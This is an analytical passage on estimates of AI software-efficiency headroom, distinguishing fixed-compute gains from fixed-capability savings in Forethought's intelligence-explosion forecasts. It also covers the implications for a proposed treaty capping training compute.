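| The data could be better | At least 3x, plausibly 300x | Guess | Unclear |
| Biology constrains the brain's methods | 3x to 100x | Guess | Unclear |
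| People vary in ability | 3x to 10x | IQ points converted into compute | Compute |
| Better learning algorithms are possible | 3x to 30x | Guess | Unclear |
| People coordinate slowly, through language | 3x to 10x | Guess | Not a training gain |

The largest factor in Davidson and Houlden's total is a saving at fixed capability, but they count it towards a gain at fixed compute. It comes from Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that training by the Chinchilla rule could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less compute. Davidson and Houlden round the top of the range to 5 OOMs.

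The same rule gives a different number at fixed compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each piece of data, so under the rule, 1e24 FLOP would train a model with about 9e10 parameters on 1.8e12 pieces of data, about 1,800 times as much as a person takes in. A brain that could learn for 1,800 lifetimes would see as much data with far more parameters, and should do at least as well using 1,800 times the compute. In that case, the gain at fixed compute is at most about 3.3 OOMs. But if the extra compute went to more synapses and the brain still learned for only 30 years, the shortage of data would limit it at any size, and it might not match the better-trained model with any amount of compute. So the upward version of this factor could be smaller than 4.5 OOMs or infinite, depending on how the extra compute is used.

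The factor for relevant data is easier to classify. Its lower figure of 3x compares the 8 hours a day that a person studies with the 24 that an AI could. An AI that studied only relevant material could match the expert with a third of the compute, or match someone who had studied for three lifetimes with all of it. The ratio is the same in both cases, provided the person kept spending the same share of each lifetime on relevant work.

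The estimate from human variation starts instead with a gain in capability. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best human mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They then convert this gain into compute. They roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 points, so 100 points equal a little over three doublings, or about 10x. This is an upward estimate by construction, and it depends on the exchange rate between IQ points and compute. If a doubling added only 15 points, the same 100 points would convert to about 100x.

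The paper's examples of better data fall under both measures. A well-organised explanation gets a student to the same level sooner, which saves compute at fixed capability. Demonstrations of superhuman performance help only a learner going beyond human level.

The biological factor is based on limits of the brain. Signals travel slowly between distant regions, the brain can't use one set of weights in several places as a Transformer does, and each synapse adjusts itself using only nearby information. These are reasons to expect some gain from software without such limits, but the range of 3x to 100x doesn't come from comparing performance or compute, so it can't be assigned to either measure. Davidson and Houlden also mention offsetting constraints on AI hardware, such as the need to move data in and out of memory.

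Better learning algorithms are ambiguous too. The human genome can't describe an algorithm longer than about 1e9 bits, while an AI could write a far longer one. In the extreme case, the AI could put knowledge directly into the program, which would save training compute at a given level of capability. A better rule for learning from experience might also save compute at a given level, or it might raise the level of capability a learner can reach. The estimate of 3x to 30x covers both effects.

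Coordination should be counted separately from the others. Copies of an AI could exchange their internal activations instead of sentences, which might make a large team much more capable. This would increase what the copies achieve together while they run, by an amount that depends on how many there are, but it wouldn't change the compute needed to train any one of them.

### The cut from 14 OOMs to 10

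Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives just under 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the high figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap.

The size of this cut is partly an accident. The paper originally gave the product of the high ends as 12 OOMs. After a commenter recalculated it as 14, Davidson corrected the product but left the final figure at 10 so as not to change the main results. The two reasons given for dividing by a hundred then had to justify dividing by ten thousand. Overlap between the factors would also lower the bottom of the range, but that stayed at 4.

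The simulation also treats every total from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely. If the gap to human learning and the gap beyond it were independent, and each uniformly distributed over its own range, totals near the middle would be more likely than those at the ends. The chance of more than 14 OOMs would then be about 8%, compared with 20% in the simulation. Davidson thinks the true uncertainty is wider than the paper's range, which would make extreme totals more likely.

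The paper checks its high totals against the historical gain of 2 OOMs at the level of GPT-2. This check has the same mismatch as the undertraining factor, and Davidson agreed when the commenter raised it. The commenter had also offered a counterexample to show that very large gains do happen, which was that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. But that is the falling price of a fixed component, so it isn't evidence about upward gains either. Davidson instead objected that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had already produced.

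He also suggested measuring upward gains directly, by training the best model possible today with the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3. Epoch AI's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 comes close to this. Its result of 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs is compatible with almost any upper limit, since five years of progress may have achieved only a small part of the possible gains.

### The same mixture in the returns to research

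Forethought's estimate of the returns to research also mixes the two measures. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress before and after the automation of AI research, criticises this part of the paper, noting that Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how much more efficiently AI has reached the same performance, then adjust upwards for capability gained at the same compute.

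The calculation starts with Epoch AI's estimate that each doubling of research effort in computer vision brought 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. This figure is then multiplied by two, based on a judgment that using a doubling of efficiency to train a more capable model is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. This step assumes that software which halves the compute needed for an existing model is also worth twice the compute for a better one, as it would be if the curves were parallel. Including improvements made after the main training run raises the estimate to 4, and accounting for the lack of growth in experiment compute lowers it to 3.

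Davidson and Houlden next adjust for hardware that no longer grows. They estimate the size of this adjustment from OpenAI's measurements, which showed that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Epoch AI had used a different method and found a halving time of 9 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

OpenAI held the capability fixed, so the hardware needed for the task shrank every year. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this in a footnote and expect that progress on fixed hardware would have been slightly faster. It might have been more than slightly faster if fixed-compute gains can exceed fixed-capability gains by as much as they did for the Transformer.

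Finally, they allow for software progress made before ASARA arrives. In the simulation, returns fall steadily, by 0.17 for each OOM of progress when the ceiling is about 10 OOMs away. They expect software to advance by 3 OOMs by 2030, which lowers the returns by about 0.5, to the median of 1.2.

Without the adjustment for fixed hardware, the same calculation would give about 2.1 instead of 1.2. Returns would then stay above one for about half the distance to the ceiling, rather than a sixth. Some adjustment is reasonable because hardware would stop growing. But the size of the adjustment comes from a measurement at fixed capability, and that size greatly affects how long progress accelerates.

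### Reading the total in the wrong direction

If the midpoint of 11 OOMs were a saving at fixed capability, training ASARA would take 1e17 FLOP. A brain uses that much compute in 100 seconds, enough time to take in 100 pieces of data at one per second.

| Total | Compute left from 1e28 FLOP | Equivalent time for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1e22 FLOP | About four months |
| 11 OOMs | 1e17 FLOP | 100 seconds |
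| 16 OOMs | 1e12 FLOP | A thousandth of a second |

Four months is a very short time in which to learn to be an AI researcher, though perhaps not impossible for software much better than a brain. A thousandth of a second is absurdly short, since it amounts to about the compute of a single pass through a large language model. So at least the top of the range can't be a downward figure, whatever one thinks of the individual factors.

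The opposite mistake is to treat the gap to human learning, such as the 5 OOMs in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, as an upper limit on the remaining efficiency gains, when it is a lower bound.

This error would also change the outcome of Forethought's simulation. If the central gap of 4 OOMs were the whole distance, the returns to research would fall by about 0.43 for each OOM of progress instead of 0.17. The 3 OOMs of progress expected before ASARA would reduce the returns from 1.7 to about 0.4. Software progress would then slow down from the moment ASARA arrived, so there would be no software intelligence explosion.

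### Two estimates from Forethought

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by Forethought in February 2025, gives a higher estimate. It starts from a hypothetical GPT-6, about 5 OOMs behind human learning. It puts GPT-6 at 1e29 FLOP by assuming that the step up from GPT-4 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It then adds 4 to 12 OOMs beyond human learning, taken from an early version of Davidson's work, for a total of 9 to 17 OOMs with a midpoint of 13.

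The August midpoint is 11 OOMs, 2 lower than the earlier one. One OOM of the drop comes from starting with an AI trained on 1e28 FLOP instead of 1e29, which has no bearing on where the limit is. The other comes from Forethought's more pessimistic judgement of the range beyond human learning, the top of which it lowered from 12 OOMs to 10.

The ends of the range also moved for other reasons. The February estimate uses a single figure of 5 OOMs for the gap to human learning, while the August paper uses a central figure of 4 and a range of 2 to 6. The new starting point lowers the bottom end from 9 OOMs to 8, and the wider range lowers it further to 6. At the top end, the wider range adds two OOMs and the change of judgement removes two, so only the new starting point has a net effect, lowering it from 17 to 16.

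The August paper also starts from a capability, ASARA, and assumes how much compute it takes, while the February note starts from a training run of a certain size, GPT-6. The note therefore has to assume that each GPT-6 computation is as useful as one in a human brain. If a model trained with 1e29 FLOP fell short of human level, today's methods would need more compute to get there, and the true gap at human level would exceed 5 OOMs.

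The February note also estimates that better chips could bring about 6 OOMs before reaching Landauer's limit. Making more chips could bring 5 OOMs using energy collected on Earth, and another 9 using all the energy of the sun. Together with 13 OOMs from software, the totals are 19 OOMs with better chips, 24 with more chips powered from Earth, and 33 with the whole output of the sun.

A sum like this is safe if software multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every budget. Otherwise, because better chips increase the budget, the software term must be the headroom at the larger budget. Suppose software headroom is 13 OOMs at 1e29 FLOP, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 times as much capability with the best software as with the starting software. Six OOMs of better chips would then raise the software headroom to 16 OOMs, for a total of 22. If the best software gained only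 half as much as the starting software, the headroom would fall to 10 and the total would be 16. The published total of 19 holds if the two gain equally.

### Figures that measure something else

Cotra's caps of 2 to 5 OOMs hold capability fixed, but they count from the software of 2020 and cover only what researchers will find by 2100. They aren't directly comparable with Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs, because the two ranges differ in starting software, measure and kind of limit.

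Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are at the low end of the debate. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. That is a forecast of how much software would improve before the acceleration ended. Progress could end there with 15 OOMs still to go if the returns to research were too low. The comparable forecast is Forethought's simulation, where in about 60% of runs a single year brings progress equivalent to at least a thousandfold (three OOMs) increase in effective compute. The two forecasts disagree, but they could do so even if everyone agreed on the limit.

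Davidson's earlier work contains a figure that is especially easy to misread. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated an "effective FLOP gap" of about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The gap runs from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can perform practically all of them. It is therefore the distance between two levels of capability on the same curve:

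log10( *N*(all tasks, *s*) / *N*(20% of tasks, *s*) )

The software *s* is the same in both terms, so the gap doesn't depend on how much better software could become. Developers can also cross it without improving software, by buying more or better chips. The 4 OOMs from ASARA to human learning match the 4 OOMs in the 2023 report only by coincidence, since the first figure compares two methods at one level of capability and the second compares two levels of capability under one method.

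The 2023 framework also assumes there is no difference between downward and upward gains. Davidson defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and treats this as equivalent to an increase in effective compute. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software, whatever model a lab trains. The AI Futures Project describes *GATE* as following the same approach, including a gap in effective compute between AI that automates 20% of tasks and AI that automates them all, but that gap isn't headroom either.

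Epoch AI's staff poll put the limit on software progress at 2 to 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The forecasting tool that uses this range has only one efficiency multiplier, so it's unclear whether the staff were thinking of models that need less compute or models that are more capable. If the curves are not parallel, two people who gave the same answer may have meant different limits.

In the final stage of the AI Futures Project's own model, progress levels off at what the project calls the limits of intelligence. The description of that stage doesn't give the distance to those limits in OOMs. The project instead defines the model's later milestones by comparing AI with people. For example, it counts an AI as superintelligent when it surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This avoids converting capability into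 compute, but it requires a scale of human ability that extends well beyond any human. Because the model lets compute keep growing, the level it ends at is not the most that a fixed compute budget could give.

The table sorts these figures by what they measure. "Benchmark" marks a distance to something software could surpass.

| Figure | Starting software | What it holds fixed | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
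| Forethought, February 2025: 9 to 17 OOMs | GPT-6, trained with 1e29 FLOP | Capability for 5 OOMs, not stated for the other 4 to 12 | Physical limit |
| Forethought, August 2025: 6 to 16 OOMs | ASARA, trained with 1e28 FLOP | Capability for 2 to 6 OOMs, nominally compute for 4 to 10 | Limit of compute efficiency, partly guessed |
| Besiroglu's calculation: 4.5 OOMs | Human learning | Capability | Benchmark set by the Chinchilla rule |
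| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: 5 OOMs | Current language models | Capability, approximately | Benchmark set by human learning |
| Cotra: 2 to 5 OOMs | Software of 2020 | Capability | What researchers will find by 2100 |
| Epoch AI's staff poll: 2 to 12 OOMs | Software of 2023 | Not distinguished | Cap on future gains |
| Erdil and Barnett: 1 OOM | Software when the explosion begins | Hardware | None, a forecast of distance travelled |
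| Open Philanthropy, 2023: 4 OOMs | The same software at both ends | Software | None, a distance between two capabilities |
| AI Futures Project: no figure in OOMs | Software when AI research is automated | Neither, since compute grows | Limits of intelligence |

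## Which measure answers which question, and how figures are converted

A government that wants to limit training runs needs a different figure than a forecaster predicting how capable AI will be after a year of automated research. The table shows which figure to use for each question.

| Question | What stays fixed | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Could a training run below a legal limit produce a dangerous capability? | The capability | *D* at that capability |
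| How capable could AI become on the chips that exist? | Training compute | *K*∗(*C*), or *U*(*C*) in OOMs |
| How many copies of a given AI could those chips run? | The capability | The possible fall in running compute |

### Would a cap on training compute hold?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5e24, and anyone can download either model.

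The cap works only while a dangerous capability takes more than 1e24 FLOP. Suppose some capability would take 1e28 FLOP with today's software. If *D* at that level is less than 4 OOMs, no software could bring the capability under the cap. If *D* is larger, the cap fails once software has improved by 4 OOMs.

*U* at a frontier budget can give the wrong answer here. In the worked example where the best software gained 1.5 units of capability per tenfold increase in compute, *D* at human level was 4 OOMs and *U* at 1e28 FLOP was 6. Subtracting 6 OOMs from 1e28 gives a requirement of 1e22 FLOP for human level, which is a hundred times too low.

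If Cotra's central figure for a human lifetime of learning is right, a person reaches adult ability with 1e24 FLOP, exactly what the cap allows. The cap could then delay human-level AI but couldn't rule it out forever. Superintelligence, which the treaty is meant to prevent, would take more compute even with the best software, but nobody knows how much more.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the requirement falls. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls 3x a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining. At that rate, a fall of 4 OOMs would take a little over eight years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

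Forethought questions the estimate that efficiency improves 3x a year. If most past improvements helped more at larger scales, some of the apparent fall in the compute needed came from growth in training runs, which a cap would stop. With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, or about 1.9x a year. At that rate, 4 OOMs of improvement would take more than fourteen years, so a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

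Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports part of this argument. It finds that advances which depend on scale can be worth 10x to 50x or more, but only to developers with enough compute. In its own small experiment, three improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined 3.5x gain.

But 1e24 FLOP is a million times the scale at which Forethought gets its 13-month figure, and the Transformer, which accounts for nearly all of that progress, is already in use. The relevant quantity for the cap is how much further the requirement can fall from here. By banning large runs, a cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that help small ones. They may have neglected such methods while compute was growing.

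The rate also depends on whether any AI already has the capability, because developers can learn from the outputs of a model that does. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to catch up on ten benchmarks fell by at least 16x a year. If a model trained with 1e26 FLOP before the ban already had a dangerous capability, then at that rate the compute needed to reproduce the capability would fall below the cap in less than two years.

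Scher and colleagues would allow the parties to change the thresholds later. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, the parties would have to lower the cap from 1e24 to 1e22 FLOP in about four years to keep pace. That would make enforcement much harder, because the treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, at a cost of about $500,000. Running at full speed, these chips would take about two years to perform 1e24 FLOP but only a week to perform 1e22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same problem at an even smaller budget, where novices could train models that help with biological weapons.

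Forethought's notes also discuss the reverse policy, proposed in *AI 2040*, which would let the largest training runs grow from 1e26 FLOP now to 1e32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. This raises the fixed-compute question of how much capability software could get from each year's larger budget. Forethought expects algorithmic progress to be hard to slow, because methods that help more at larger scales become easier to notice as the runs grow.

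### Cheaper systems or better ones

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued that they would probably buy more. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling quickly, so companies had mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models.

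A lab can also do some of each, because it can use the same method in more than one training run. If it has 1e26 FLOP and finds a tenfold improvement, it could rebuild its old 1e26-FLOP model with 1e25 FLOP and use the remaining 9e25 to train a new model that would have taken 9e26 FLOP without the improvement.

This works only if the improvement still gives a tenfold gain at the higher level. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in V3, unlike distillation, to help even at scales nobody has tried. It also describes a future in which AI has stopped opening up new uses and nearly everyone already has a good enough model. Halving the compute needed to run that model would then mainly reduce companies' spending.

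### How many copies?

The number of copies a lab can run depends on running efficiency, which may improve by only half as many orders of magnitude as training efficiency. A million-fold fall in training compute would therefore let the same chips run between a thousand and a million times as many copies, each no more capable than before.

Forethought considers whether reducing the compute needed to run each copy could, on its own, keep software progress accelerating, which requires returns to research above one. It lowers Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to about 1 to get an estimate for running efficiency. It then raises this to between 1 and 2 because developers can also reduce the compute a model needs after training, for example by removing parameters or storing numbers less precisely. Epoch AI's estimates for running efficiency in other fields range from 0.8 for computer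 chess to 1.6 for Boolean satisfiability, a kind of logic problem, with linear programming at 1.1.

Forethought concludes that returns above one are fairly likely even without better capabilities. However, the range of 1 to 2 omits the deductions that lowered Forethought's main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Those deductions account for constant hardware and for progress made before AI research is automated. If they also apply here, the returns are about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration would then depend on AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper, and therefore on fixed-compute gains.

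### Turning better models into copies

Forethought converts gains in runtime efficiency and capability into numbers of parallel copies so that it can combine them in one simulation. A doubling of training efficiency lets a lab train a model with twice the effective compute and run that model with about 1.4 times less compute. Forethought counts these two benefits together as roughly two doublings of the number of copies.

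The 1.4 is the square root of two, which the Chinchilla rule gives if the whole gain comes from making models smaller. Running a model with 1.4 times less compute allows 1.4 times as many copies, or half a doubling. The improvement in capability must therefore be worth the other one and a half doublings.

The estimate of two doublings is rough. Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Forethought gave more weight to the experiments. The returns to research scale with this number. With 1.7, the median returns would be about 1.0 instead of 1.2, and progress would begin to slow almost at once. With 2.5, they would be about 1.5, and progress would accelerate for a third of the distance to the ceiling.

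### Turning OOMs into years

Forethought also restates its 6 to 16 OOMs as 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective training compute has recently grown by about 10x, or one OOM, a year. These are years of total progress, including progress from more and better chips. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half, so software alone, at its recent pace, would take 12 to 32 years to produce the same gain. For three years of total progress to happen in one year on constant hardware, software would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

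The number of years depends on the growth rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses about 15x a year, or 1.2 OOMs, which would convert the same range to about 5 to 13 years.

The conversion also assumes that every OOM improves what the best models can do, as past years of progress did. An OOM of headroom that only reduced the compute needed to reach human level would equal zero years of such progress. The first 2 to 6 OOMs of Forethought's range come from a comparison at human level, so counting them as years assumes that the same methods would help as much above that level.

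### Do the ceiling and the software level use the same unit?

Forethought assumes that training efficiency has recently doubled every 6 months, but software counted in copies has doubled every 3 months. The simulation would stop at the wrong point if its ceiling were in one unit and its software level in the other.

A note in Forethought's paper sets the ceiling at 4 doublings of effective compute for each year of progress. That fits the 6-month figure, since training efficiency doubles twice a year and compute, the other half of progress, adds 2 more doublings. If each doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of copies, a year of distance equals 8 doublings of software. The 3-month figure gives the same answer, since software doubles 4 times a year and a year of total progress is worth two years of software progress.

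The published pseudocode takes the number of doublings to the ceiling as an input but doesn't show how to calculate it. Someone could enter 4 doublings for each year of progress instead of 8, and the explosion would then end halfway to the intended limit. The results show that Forethought didn't do this. In 18% of its runs, at least ten years of progress happen within a single year, which takes 80 doublings of software. At 4 doublings per year of progress, even the most distant ceiling, 16 years of progress away, would allow only 64.

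The units appear to match, but the conversion rates differ slightly. Four doublings a year is 16x, while Forethought converted OOMs into years at 10x a year. A ceiling of 11 OOMs therefore becomes 11 years, then 44 doublings of effective compute, or about 13 OOMs. This makes the simulated limit about a fifth higher, in OOMs, than the estimate it is based on.

### What a million-fold gain would buy

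Greenblatt's median guess is that software would add about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In an essay for Redwood Research, he converts this into numbers of AI researchers, starting with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher and thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

After 6 OOMs there are 1,000 times as many copies, each about 4 times as fast. That makes 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, or the equivalent of 4 billion workers. Each copy also gains 1.2 standard deviations of ability per OOM, or 7.2 in total, which puts it about 6 standard deviations above the best people in a typical research field.

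Greenblatt calls the whole exercise speculative. He expects that a lab that focused entirely on ability would gain only slightly more of it, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per OOM, because many advances make AI cheaper or faster without making it smarter.

The figure for ability is the least certain. On exams with known human results, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, which Greenblatt estimates had 1 to 1.5 OOMs less effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 in AP calculus. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and a Go program's progress during training suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt's final estimate is close to the exam results.

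The translation also assumes that the gains continue at the same rate far beyond human ability. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, and Greenblatt's AI would be about 11 above the median. He thinks human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9 standard deviations, so there is nobody to compare such an AI with.

Greenblatt's alternative is to measure ability by rank, where each OOM is equivalent to moving, for example, from 20th best to best. After 6 OOMs, the AI would be as good as the best person from a million Earths, which is only about 2 standard deviations above the best person on our Earth. Greenblatt thinks this measure is too pessimistic above the human range, because the best Go programs would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

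He also offers a method that avoids OOMs. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median researcher at an AI company to that of the best few, and automation then brings five years' worth of progress in one year. AI would then surpass the best researchers by two and a half times the gap between them and the median. That gap is about 3 standard deviations, so AI would be about 7.5 standard deviations above the best researchers, which is close to the other estimate. But the method requires measuring how quickly AI crossed the human range and adjusting for any help AI had already given to research.

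All these versions require the 6 OOMs to be gains at fixed compute. If they were savings at fixed capability, the lab would have between 20 million and 20 billion copies of the original researchers, and the copies would be no smarter than the originals.

### Using a fixed-capability rate for fixed hardware

An estimate of the returns to research in a software intelligence explosion should measure progress on constant hardware. Forethought's adjustment of 9/16 only approximates this, because the 16-month doubling time comes from matching AlexNet's performance with ever smaller training runs. If new methods tend to help more at larger scales, measured progress is fastest when training runs are growing and slowest when they are shrinking. Progress at constant compute would then have a doubling time between 9 and 16 months.

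A doubling time of 12 months, for example, would give returns of about 2.3 instead of 1.7. After the deduction for progress made before AI research is automated, the median would be about 1.6 instead of 1.2. Progress would then accelerate for more than a third of the distance to the ceiling, compared with a sixth in the published version.

The true value could also lie outside that range. Some methods help less at larger scales, which would reverse the order. The two estimates also come from different kinds of measurement, so hardware may explain only part of the difference between them.

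Forethought's later comparison for language models does hold compute constant. Its doubling times of 7 and 13 months give a ratio of 0.54, close to 9/16 (0.56). This gives the adjustment some support, although a lab automating its research would work at perhaps ten billion times the scale on which the 13-month figure is based.
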